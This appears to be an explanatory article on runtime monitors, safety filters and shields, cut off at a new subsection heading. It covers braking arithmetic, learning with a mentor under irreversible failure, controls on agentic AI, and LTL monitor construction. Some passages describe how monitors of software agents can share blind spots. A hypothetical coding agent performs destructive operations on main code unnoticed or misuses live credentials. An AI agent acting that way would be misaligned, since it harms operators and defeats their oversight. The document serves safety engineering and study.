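# Runtime monitoring and safety shields: how automated systems predict and prevent their own failures

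## What runtime monitors, fallback controllers and shields do

Runtime monitoring is the practice of checking an automated system, such as an aircraft, a car, a factory robot or a program that acts on a computer, while it operates. A separate mechanism, called a runtime monitor, observes the system and reports whether it meets a stated requirement, has broken it or is about to. Engineers often connect the monitor to something that can act on the report: a simpler controller that takes over, a filter that corrects commands, or a shield that blocks dangerous actions. Circuit breakers, which cut the current when it grows too large, and anti-lock brakes, which pump when the wheels skid, are simple versions. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives both as examples of safety devices that act when a system leaves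 its normal operating range.

### The control loop

An automated system runs in a loop. Sensors measure the system and its surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as brakes or motors carry out the command. The surroundings change in response, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the controller is called the agent and everything outside it the environment.

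For example, a car might be travelling along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Its state, the facts that determine what it can still do, consists of its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The main controller may be a human driver or a neural network, but this makes little difference to the protective mechanisms.

A runtime monitor observes this loop from outside. It reads the measurements, and sometimes the commands, and outputs a verdict. The verdict affects how the car drives only if a person or another part of the system acts on it.

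A fallback controller runs alongside the main one and keeps its own command ready, which for the car is full braking. A switch determines which controller's command reaches the brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides the protective part of this system into a monitor, a fallback controller and the decision logic that controls the switch.

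A safety filter sits between the controller and the actuators. It receives the system's state and the desired command, and returns the command that the actuators will execute. That command must keep the system within its safety constraints and otherwise stay as close as possible to the desired one. When a vehicle is far from an obstacle, the two commands are identical. Nearer the obstacle, a filter may ease off the throttle at a distance where a system that switches to a fallback controller would still do nothing, only to brake hard later.

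A shield does a similar job, typically for systems that choose among a limited number of separate actions. Its designers compute it from a model of the system and its surroundings. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields placed after the agent, which check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe, and shields placed before the agent, which give it a list of safe actions to choose from.

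| Mechanism | Place in the loop | Output | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Beside the loop, reading from it | A verdict | A warning sounds |
| Fallback controller | Beside the main controller, behind a switch | A complete command of its own | The car brakes fully |
| Safety filter | Between controller and actuators | The desired command, corrected if necessary | The car slows as much as it must |
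| Shield before the choice | Ahead of the agent | A list of permitted actions | "Accelerate" is missing from the list |
| Shield after the choice | Between agent and environment | The chosen action or a safe substitute | "Brake" replaces "accelerate" |

These terms have looser meanings in the literature than in the table. Hobbs and colleagues use "safety filter" for both switching and correcting. Their broader term is runtime assurance, in which an unverified controller acts only while a verified mechanism can still keep the system safe. They count "sandboxing", "emergency braking" and "conflict resolution" among its other names, since engineers in many fields invented the idea independently. The fallback controller alone has half a dozen names, two of which differ in meaning. A recovery controller steps in for an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, whereas a reversionary controller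 takes over and completes the remaining tasks itself, perhaps less well.

### Detecting, predicting and preventing

The word "monitoring" covers three jobs that are easily confused. One is detecting, which means establishing that a failure has happened. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) limits runtime verification to checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a requirement, typically without influencing the run. A detector of this kind on the car would report the collision but not prevent it. The report could still be used to call an ambulance or show the manufacturer what to repair.

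Leucker and Schallhart also distinguish a failure, which is a difference between observed and required behaviour, from a fault, which is a deviation in the system's current state that may lead to a failure. For example, mud on a camera is a fault that may lead to a crash, which is a failure. Prediction takes place after the fault appears and before the failure occurs. Salfner's lecture *Proactive Fault Management* (2012) defines online failure prediction as using data gathered during operation to identify situations that will probably turn into a failure. The output is either a yes or no, or a number that grades how failure-prone the situation is. One of his examples of an early symptom is the steady fall in free memory when a program has a memory leak, meaning it fails to release memory it no longer needs.

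A failure forecast has no effect until the system acts on it, which takes time. In Salfner's scheme, the system diagnoses the problem, schedules a countermeasure, and then executes it. The countermeasure may prevent the failure or only prepare for the repair so that the system recovers sooner.

Preventing a failure requires the ability to alter unsafe commands, which Hobbs and colleagues treat as the critical feature of runtime assurance. It does not always require predicting the failure during operation. For example, lift designers know in advance that moving with the doors open is dangerous, so they install an interlock, a device that makes two conditions mutually exclusive. It keeps the doors shut while the lift moves and keeps the lift still while the doors are open.

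A mechanism can predict failures well and still be bad at preventing them, or the reverse. A monitor that warned of every collision half a second ahead, with no false alarms, would predict perfectly, but its warnings would come too late for a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second to stop.

### One car and its vocabulary

A trace is the record of one run so far. For the car, the trace contains its distance and speed at each measurement since the drive began. Every trace a monitor reads is finite, because the rest of the run has not happened yet.

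A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, in this case that the car never touches the obstacle. A finite trace can show that the car has touched the obstacle, but while the car is still moving, it can't show that the car never will. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue that a monitor needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", beside true and false. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because however late the car is, it may still arrive. Adding a deadline makes it one, as in Könighofer and colleagues' example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

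A recoverable state is one from which some available action can still avoid the failure. If full braking from 20 metres per second stops a car in 40 metres, a car travelling at that speed is in a recoverable state 41 metres from an obstacle but not at 39 metres. A monitor that checked only for contact would detect no problem at 39 metres, because the car has not yet hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The point of no return is the last moment at which the state is still recoverable, which in the first example is when the car passes the 40-metre mark.

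Where that point lies depends on assumptions about the road and the obstacle. The stopping distance is longer on ice, and 41 metres is no longer enough if the obstacle is another vehicle that may roll forward. Under the strictest definition used by Könighofer and colleagues, a state is dangerous if the environment could make an unsafe state unavoidable whatever the agent does, however unlikely the environment is to behave that way. A cautious designer therefore sets the boundary further out than one who assumes the other vehicle will stay still, and both can be correct under their own models.

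Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. An alarm at 60 metres gives 3 seconds of lead time if the car holds its speed. Braking must begin within the first second to avoid the crash, because the car passes the point of no return 2 seconds before impact. An alarm at 30 metres gives 1.5 seconds, which is too late to avoid the crash, though braking would still halve the impact speed.

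The remaining terms describe a monitor's record over many runs. If 10 of 10,000 approaches to an obstacle would end in a collision without intervention, the failure prevalence, the share of runs that end in failure, is 0.1 per cent. A monitor that raises an alarm on 9 of those 10 has a detection rate of 90 per cent. Salfner calls this rate recall, a common alternative name. If the monitor also raises an alarm on 100 of the 9,990 harmless approaches, its false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent. Despite the high detection rate and low false-alarm rate, 100 of the 109 alarms are false.

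Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed failure a Type II error. Hobbs and colleagues note that the tolerable rate of each depends on the system. Lift doors must hardly ever miss a person standing between them, and a needless reopening does little harm. In a system that automatically pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground, false alarms must be very rare because each one interrupts the mission. Salfner adds that frequent wrong predictions can lower a system's availability, which failure prediction is supposed to raise.

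### Why testing and proof before deployment leave a gap

Manufacturers would prefer to establish that a car is safe before it leaves the factory. Testing covers only the inputs someone chose, so it is especially likely to miss rare failures. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, designers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", a threshold of about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log that many hours.

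Model checking is an automatic method that examines all possible executions of a model, so it can prove that a property holds in every case. But realistic systems often have too many states to generate, a problem called state explosion. Even a successful proof applies only to the model, and Leucker and Schallhart list several ways in which the running system can differ from the model or fall outside it. The implementation may behave slightly differently, a library may come without source code, and a precise description of the surroundings may not exist. Without that description, the proof rests on assumptions about the surroundings, which have to be checked during operation.

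A monitor also has an easier problem than a model checker, because it checks whether one trace is permitted rather than whether every possible trace is. According to Leucker and Schallhart, when requirements are written as nondeterministic finite automata (simple machines that read a trace step by step), the single-trace problem is NLOGSPACE-complete and the general problem is PSPACE-complete, a provably harder class. A monitor can also work on a black box. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitors left in the finished product as "testing forever". The drawback is that such testing finds a bad run while it is under way, possibly with passengers on board.

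Safety is even harder to assure when the controller is learned. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that testing a model's accuracy, the variety of its inputs or how many of its neurons the tests activate gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. They add that formal verification is very difficult to apply directly to a large neural network, because the methods scale poorly and correct behaviour is hard to specify. Their paper is a research agenda that draws on discussions at a specialist seminar, so its claims rest more on informed opinion than on measurement. Hobbs and colleagues had already judged that neural controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

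In runtime assurance, engineers verify the small protective mechanism thoroughly and leave the large controller unverified. Verification then gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they update the controller. They still have to check the protective mechanism before deployment, and its guarantee still depends on a model. Könighofer and colleagues state explicitly that a shield cannot avoid a danger that its model leaves out. For example, a shield computed for the car on dry roads offers no guarantee on ice.

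Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. In other cases, they still want some confidence in the main controller to begin with, and they warn that the extra mechanism adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

### From watchdog timers to learned controllers

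The early devices needed little theory. A watchdog timer is a counter that a program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the machine. Like an interlock, the timer guards against one specific danger and does not depend on how the main system works internally.

By the 1990s a harder problem was how to change the software of machines that had to keep running. Sha and colleagues describe a factory where the line manager refused a change that had improved yields on a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had brought down the whole process. The usual protection, running identical programs on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help. An upgrade had no effect unless engineers installed it on a majority of the computers, and then a bug in it would make the system fail. The Simplex architecture, which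 pairs a new or complex controller with a trusted one, was developed to make such upgrades safe. Sha restated the principle in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, treats it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the pair has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Runtime verification developed separately, out of model checking. The name dates from a workshop in 2001, and researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center did some of the early work, with spacecraft and rovers in mind. Later researchers concentrated on generating monitors automatically from requirements written in a formal logic. During the 2010s, formal methods researchers moved from reporting violations to blocking them, using shield synthesis, which automatically computes a shield from a requirement and a model. Reinforcement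 learning was an obvious application because an agent that learns by trying actions will try harmful ones. A shield can block those actions both during training and afterwards.

Hobbs and colleagues attribute the recent popularity of runtime assurance partly to autonomous machines moving from remote sites to places with people, and partly to computers now being fast enough to simulate an escape manoeuvre in time to use the result. The main controllers have also changed. Zheng and colleagues write about cars and drones that incorporate foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data that can interpret images, follow instructions and plan. The runtime layer of their proposed design is still a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs under a monitor and a verified controller is ready to take over. The foundation models don't control the machine directly,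 but handle tasks such as interpreting a scene or proposing a plan. Independent checks test their output wherever engineers can formally define a correct output.

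## Why failures that cannot be undone have to be foreseen

When a web server crashes, an operator can restart it and read the logs, so a monitor that reports the crash a second late does little harm. In a car, the same delay can lead to a collision that cannot be undone. Three arguments suggest that a system has to foresee failures of this kind. They concern how long a response takes, what a system can learn from its own mistakes, and acts that become final in an instant.

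### The time a response takes

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and brakes hard on a dry road, losing 8 metres per second of speed every second. The 40-metre stop in the earlier example corresponds to weaker braking, at 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a stops in v²/(2a), here 400/16 = 25 metres. If the brakes take effect half a second after the alarm, the car first covers another 10 metres at full speed, so the point of no return is 35 metres from the obstacle. An alarm at 10 metres is too late to slow the car before impact, because the car reaches the obstacle just as the brakes begin to act.

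The lead time an alarm needs is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or τ + v/(2a), where τ is the delay. For this car it is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 seconds. At 40 metres per second it is 3 seconds, and the stopping distance is 120 metres. A faster sensor or processor can shorten only τ, because the other term depends on the speed, the brakes and the road.

In general, the alarm must come early enough that the system is still in a recoverable state when the response takes effect. If the system has finitely many states, designers can compute exactly which ones are recoverable, but for many robots they have to measure how often a recovery succeeds.

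Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar condition for software agents that write code or trade. Their monograph is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. In their model, an agent that starts to misbehave drifts towards a limit while a set of monitors takes noisy readings at fixed intervals. The expected time to detect the drift plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the drift takes to reach the limit. In one example, a trading program is 2 units below its limit on leverage (borrowing relative to capital) and drifts by 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. The readings are so noisy that the monitors need about 35 of them to detect the drift with confidence. With ten readings a second, detection takes 3.5 seconds and reaction another 0.05. With one reading every 30 seconds, detection takes about 17 minutes,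 long after the program has passed its limit.

In practice, the condition needs some margin. The drift is partly random, so if detection and reaction take exactly as long as the escape time, an agent crosses the limit in at least half of all cases. Nagaraj and Lee also assume that an intervention stops the drift immediately. A car keeps moving after the driver brakes, which is why the braking calculation has a second term.

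This argument is close to arithmetic and hard to dispute, but it requires less foresight than it may seem to. A rule that brakes whenever the gap falls below 35 metres, like the lift interlock, needs no forecast during operation. It relies on an engineer's figures for how the car brakes, and the rule is wrong if those figures are wrong. On ice, where the same brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 110 metres to stop, so under the 35-metre rule it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second.

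### Learning when a mistake ends the run

A system might learn its limits from experience instead of relying on an engineer's figures. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that this makes sense only if the learner can recover from every mistake. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle.

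The setting is online learning, in which an agent has to perform well while it is still learning. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input, chooses an action and earns a payoff between 0 and 1. Researchers usually add up the payoffs and measure regret, the shortfall against a reference policy (a rule that assigns an action to every input). They count learning as successful if the average regret per round tends to zero as T grows. An agent can meet that standard while making any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rarer.

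Plaut and colleagues redefine the payoff as the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99 per cent safe in each of 100 rounds would score 99 out of 100 if the payoffs were added, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is only 37 per cent. Low average regret does not guarantee safety either. If the extra risk per round is 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, the average regret tends to zero as T grows. But over 10,000 rounds the extra risk is 1 per cent per round, and the agent is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

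The agent can't observe these payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. The mentor follows a fixed policy, not necessarily the best one, and when asked shows what it would do with the current input. Plaut and colleagues want two quantities to tend to zero as T grows: the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

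They also assume local generalisation, which lets the agent apply an answer to inputs it has not asked about. Under this assumption, the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, for two inputs x and x′, taking the mentor's action for x′ instead of its action for x when the input is x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

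Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. According to Theorem 4.1, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case expected gap between mentor and agent approaches 1. A gap of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause it. The theorem holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

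The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and gives the agent two actions. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, local generalisation still holds, and the agent can't use the answer for one section to learn which action is safe in the next. Since f is larger than the number of questions but smaller than the number of rounds, the agent asks no questions in most sections and can only guess there.

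For example, suppose a million rounds are divided into 10,000 sections, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, or about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 on average and never more than 1 in 20,000. Although each risk is tiny, together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 75,000.

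Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy is not arbitrarily complicated. For Theorem 5.2, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "brake if the gap is below some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at a larger gap without also braking at a smaller one. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the inputs are spread out enough that an adversary can't choose the most damaging one. If an adversary can, they require a finite Littlestone dimension instead, a stricter condition that even the threshold rules don't meet.

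The algorithm has two components. The first limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives every candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random moments, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, and picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The second component limits how much harm each mistake can do. It finds the nearest input at which the mentor chose the proposed action, and if that input is too far away, the agent queries the mentor instead of acting.

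For an input with n dimensions, the extra risk of catastrophe over the entire run shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) at most, which is slower than T. For a one-dimensional input, the two rates are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6).

The distance check works as a predictive monitor because it flags an unfamiliar input before the agent acts on it. It depends heavily on the assumption of local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues show that without an assumption like this, the agent might have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even with a simple class of policies and well-spread inputs.

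A point of no return can be this sort of cliff. If the mentor always brakes at the last moment, 35 metres from the obstacle, then coasting is safe just before that point and fatal just after it, and no moderate value of L fits. If the mentor brakes at 50 metres, an agent that copies the wrong action has 15 metres to correct the mistake, and an L of about 1/15 per metre is enough. In this example, a cautious mentor is easier to learn from than one who brakes at the last moment.

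### Irreversible dynamics and the need for reward

The 2024 model rewards the agent only for avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the agent to do useful work. Its environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent may be unable to leave some states, and nobody resets it.

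Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Some earlier researchers compared the agent with the best policy on the states it reached, so an agent stuck in Hell counted as a success because no action there was any better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor that starts in the same place but follows its own path.

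Their proof has three steps:

- They convert an ordinary learning algorithm, which sees the correct answer every time, into one that sees it only at randomly chosen moments.
- They add the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar states, which yields an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
- They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe throughout their class of environments also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

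The last step requires the guarantee to hold for every environment in the class, because avoiding catastrophe in one environment does not ensure a high reward there.

The final result, Theorem 10, is that the lost reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, at a rate of roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states and irreversible errors. They acknowledge that this growth is barely slower than T when n, the number of dimensions, is large. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound allows more than 500,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

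These theorems support a limited form of the claim that irreversible failures have to be foreseen. An agent can't learn of a fatal danger by meeting it and then use the lesson in the same run, so it needs another source of knowledge. That source can be a mentor, a policy that engineers already know to be safe, or training in a laboratory where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues also suggest near misses, such as a bad but survivable case of food poisoning that makes someone careful about food. They argue for runtime help because general-purpose agents will eventually meet situations that the laboratory left out. This is a plausible judgement about deployment, but the theorems don't prove it.

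### Acts that become final at once

Braking works because the car takes time to reach the obstacle, but some actions leave no time to intervene. An executed trade or a sent payment may be impossible to recall. Nagaraj and Lee model such an action as a random event with a constant hazard Λ, meaning that if it has not happened already, it happens in any short interval dt with probability Λ·dt. The probability that it does not happen in one interval is 1 − Λ·dt, and multiplying these probabilities over a period T gives exp(−ΛT), so the probability that it happens within the period is 1 − exp(−ΛT).

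At a hazard of 0.01 a day, the probability of failure is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent, over 100 days and 95 per cent over 300 days. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that these figures stay the same regardless of the number of monitors, the alarm threshold, the sampling schedule or the power to intervene. Only "prevention", by which they mean making the act unavailable to the agent beforehand, can lower the cumulative hazard, Λ.

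This conclusion follows almost entirely from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that the act takes no time and that its hazard depends only on which actions the agent has available, not on anything the runtime controller does. If the controller can't affect the hazard, it can't affect the probability either. They acknowledge this and present the result as a corollary of the assumption. In their simulations, the probability was constant to within 0.004 across monitors, thresholds and schedules. But they generated the times of the catastrophes independently of the controller, so the simulations check the formula and provide no evidence about real agents.

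They defend the assumption by arguing that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and that the controller learns of the act only when it happens. This rules out a halt triggered by the act itself, but the agent could still be halted for some other reason. If an operator switches the agent off after 50 days because of an unrelated fault, and it can no longer send payments, the probability falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

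Visible precursors would make a bigger difference. Suppose that some irreversible acts follow a recognisable sign, such as an unusual series of failed logins, early enough for the controller to respond. If a monitor catches a share r of all irreversible acts in time and the intervention always works, the effective hazard is (1 − r)Λ. With r = 0.9, the probability of an irreversible act over 100 days falls to about 10 per cent. If only half of the acts have a precursor, even a perfect monitor can't bring that probability below 39 per cent. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends on how often irreversible acts come without warning, and Nagaraj and Lee have no measurements of this. They consider a hazard that is higher while the agent is misbehaving, which would make misbehaviour a precursor, but they assume that the controller can't end the misbehaviour.

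Nagaraj and Lee also use "runtime" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean a loop that detects a problem and then reacts. They classify a hard limit at an order gateway as prevention, since it stops an oversized trade before it reaches the exchange. But such a gateway checks each order while the system runs, and engineers who work on runtime assurance would call it a safety filter or a shield. The result is therefore an argument against watching irreversible acts and reacting afterwards, and it does not apply to mechanisms that check a command before execution.

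### Fragile predictions

One objection to all three arguments is that foresight is unreliable. Huang summarises a workshop paper by the computer scientist Steven Gribble, who observed that designers usually make a system robust by predicting its operating conditions and building for those. Gribble called this "precognition" and argued that a system that relies on it alone tends to be fragile. The parts of a complex system depend on each other in ways that nobody has mapped, so a small disturbance can spread and cause a failure that no one predicted. He preferred to assume that failures will happen and to build in spare capacity, limits on incoming work, and a way for the system to observe itself and adjust.

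Adding monitors does not necessarily solve this problem, because they can share a blind spot. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if the errors of N equally noisy monitors have a correlation of r, averaging their readings leaves a share r + (1 − r)/N of a single monitor's error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors leave 60 per cent of it, and a thousand still leave about 50 per cent. If every monitor omits the same information, adding more of them does not help. In their example, a coding agent's monitors count destructive operations but do not record the targets. If the agent starts performing the same number of these operations on the main version of the code instead of a scratch copy, none of the monitors detects the change.

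The objection is convincing against relying on foresight alone, but much of Gribble's alternative fits well with runtime protection. Braking at 50 metres instead of 35 is a form of spare capacity that helps against unidentified errors, such as worn tyres or a slow sensor. A monitor is a form of self-observation. The exception is adapting after a failure, which requires the system to survive it.

### Information that causes the failure

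Another objection is that better information can be dangerous. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, studies situations in which failure is permanent and people's beliefs can trigger it, the standard case being a bank run. Suppose depositors think there is a 70 per cent chance that their bank is sound, they all withdraw if it falls below 50 per cent, and only a run can destroy the bank. Without further news, the bank survives. A perfectly accurate public report would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing that the bank is unsound, and the bank would then collapse. A vaguer report might never push depositors' belief below 50 per cent.

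Kirk generalises from this mechanism in three theorems. When beliefs trigger failure in this way, maximum transparency gives the lowest chance of survival over any finite period (Theorem 1). Some games have no equilibrium that reliably avoids collapse under full transparency, but do have one when information is vague enough (Theorem 2). If players in such games can jointly fix the quality of their information in advance, they will choose some vagueness (Theorem 3).

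The general claim is too broad, because greater precision does harm only when the belief starts on the safe side of the trigger. If the depositors in the example start at 40 per cent, they run immediately, and an accurate report would save the bank 40 per cent of the time. Kirk's worked example also appears to contain an error. The true value is 1 and the withdrawal threshold is below 1, so the probability that a player withdraws tends to 0 as the signals become exact. The probability of failure therefore also tends to 0, but Kirk gives it as 1.

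The narrower point still matters when an alarm reaches people whose reaction can cause the failure. It doesn't apply to the car, because measuring the distance to an obstacle doesn't move the obstacle closer. Kirk also assumes that nobody can privately obtain better information, which would be hard to ensure in a real bank. And the designer of a protective system usually chooses what happens after an alarm, so if the response causes the damage, the designer can change it and keep the accurate sensor.

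### Making the act reversible

A more practical objection is that prediction may be the wrong thing to work on. Designers can often make an action reversible, delay when it becomes final, or remove the system's ability to perform it. Nagaraj and Lee give examples of removal that they regard as normal practice: revoking a coding agent's credentials for the live system instead of raising an alarm when the agent misuses them, and giving a customer-service agent no access to payments. In their model this reduces the hazard to zero, which no monitor achieves. Slowing the car helps in a similar way, though a collision is still possible. At 10 metres per second it needs just over 11 metres to stop, including the half-second delay, instead of 35.

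Removing an agent's access to payments makes it less useful, because it can no longer issue refunds. Delay preserves more of the system's usefulness. A settlement period, a confirmation step or a staged release puts time between starting an act and making it final. Nagaraj and Lee note that their impossibility result no longer holds once there is such an interval, and that the act comes to resemble a reversible one as the interval grows longer than the time needed for detection and reaction. This is also the reason to ask a person to approve a software agent's irreversible actions. Physical systems offer fewer opportunities for delay, because nobody can pause a moving car while a reviewer considers the next command.

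Delaying an act prevents a failure only if someone or something checks the act before it takes effect. A bank that holds every transfer for a day can cancel a fraudulent one if its monitor needs an hour to recognise it, but if nobody examines the transfers during that day, the bank loses the same money a day later. Designers also have to recognise in advance which acts need the delay. Exporting a customer record looks reversible because someone can delete the file, but by then the recipient may have copied it.

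## Monitors that check written rules and look ahead

A rule such as "no payment without approval" is ambiguous about whether the approval must come first and whether one approval covers later payments. Before a program can check the rule, engineers have to write it in a formal language that gives it exactly one meaning. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. A tool can then automatically translate the formula into a monitor.

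### From a rule to a monitor

LTL treats a run as an infinite sequence of steps. At each step, every statement on a fixed list, such as "the door is open", is either true or false. Formulas combine these statements using "not" (¬), "and", "or", "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
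- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

"The car never touches the obstacle" becomes G ¬contact, and "every request eventually gets an answer" becomes G(request → F answer).

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give an example from C++ programming. A program should not start a parallel thread until it has finished initialising, because the locks that coordinate threads may not exist before then. They write this rule as ¬spawn U init, where "spawn" means that a thread starts and "init" means that initialisation is complete.

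A monitor reads only the trace so far, so Bauer and colleagues define its verdict by how the trace could continue. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

The tool uses automata to avoid trying the continuations one by one. It translates the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata. These are finite machines that accept an infinite sequence if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The tool then removes every state from which an automaton can no longer accept any sequence. If the automaton for the rule later has no state to move to, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is false. The verdict is true if this happens to the automaton for the negation, because then no continuation can break the rule.

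For the thread rule, both automata stay in the same state while neither event happens. The automaton for the rule finishes on "init" and gets stuck on "spawn" without "init". The automaton for the negation does the reverse.

| Trace so far | Automaton for the rule | Automaton for the negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no event | waiting | waiting | inconclusive |
| no event, init | finished | stuck | true |
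| no event, init, spawn | finished | stuck | true |
| no event, spawn | stuck | finished | false |
| no event, spawn, init | stuck | finished | false |

Finally, the tool merges the two automata into one deterministic machine with as few states as possible. Here it has three, one for each verdict. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues found the monitors to be small in practice. They tried 97 formulas from a public collection of software specifications. For the 54 on which a monitor could ever reach a verdict, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

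The monitor gives its verdict at the earliest step at which the formula and the trace so far determine it. Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues call this ability anticipation in *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*. Some other methods are slower because their timing depends on how the formula is written. For example, G p, G(p or X false) and G(p or F false) are equivalent, since "false" never holds. If p fails at the second step, a method that looks for a complete explanation in the formula reports the violation of G p at once. It needs one more step for G(p or X false), and it never reports the violation of G(p or F false). The automata-based monitor reports all three immediately.

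### Rules that no finite trace can decide

A finite trace can refute a safety property such as G ¬contact ("contact never happens") but not confirm it, while it can confirm F arrive ("the car eventually arrives") but not refute it.

No finite trace can settle whether G(request → F answer) holds. An outstanding request may still get an answer, and even if every request so far has had one, the next may not. The monitor for such a rule has a single state and outputs "inconclusive" forever. Bauer and colleagues got this result for 43 of the 97 formulas they tried (a later passage in their paper gives 44). The formulas came from real specifications, so the problem is common.

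A long run of inconclusive verdicts can also be hard to interpret. If the rule is a safety property and the verdict stays inconclusive forever, the system has obeyed the rule. This does not hold for every rule that a monitor can decide, and Bauer and colleagues give ((p or q) U r) or G p as an example. A run where only p ever holds satisfies this formula and one where only q ever holds breaks it, but the monitor reports "inconclusive" at every step of both.

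Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that "inconclusive" is the absence of an answer rather than a third truth value. Engineers therefore can't monitor the parts of a rule separately and combine the verdicts. Before the first step, both parts of "F a or F ¬a" are inconclusive on their own, but the whole formula is true because a must either hold or not hold at that step. The parts of "F b or F ¬c" are also inconclusive, and so is the whole formula. Earlier researchers had concluded that nobody could define the three-valued logic from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues do so by assigning each part the set of traces that settle it, instead of a verdict, and they checked their proofs by computer.

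The simplest remedy for an undecidable rule is to add a deadline, like the drone's 30 minutes. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) proposes monitors that also report when they can safely give up, and it approximates an undecidable rule with the closest rules a monitor can check. For example, if a rule requires a lift to keep its doors shut while moving and to return to the ground floor infinitely often, a monitor can still check the doors. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is certain to become correct eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes, so it is little help against a failure that cannot be undone.

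### Adding a model of the system

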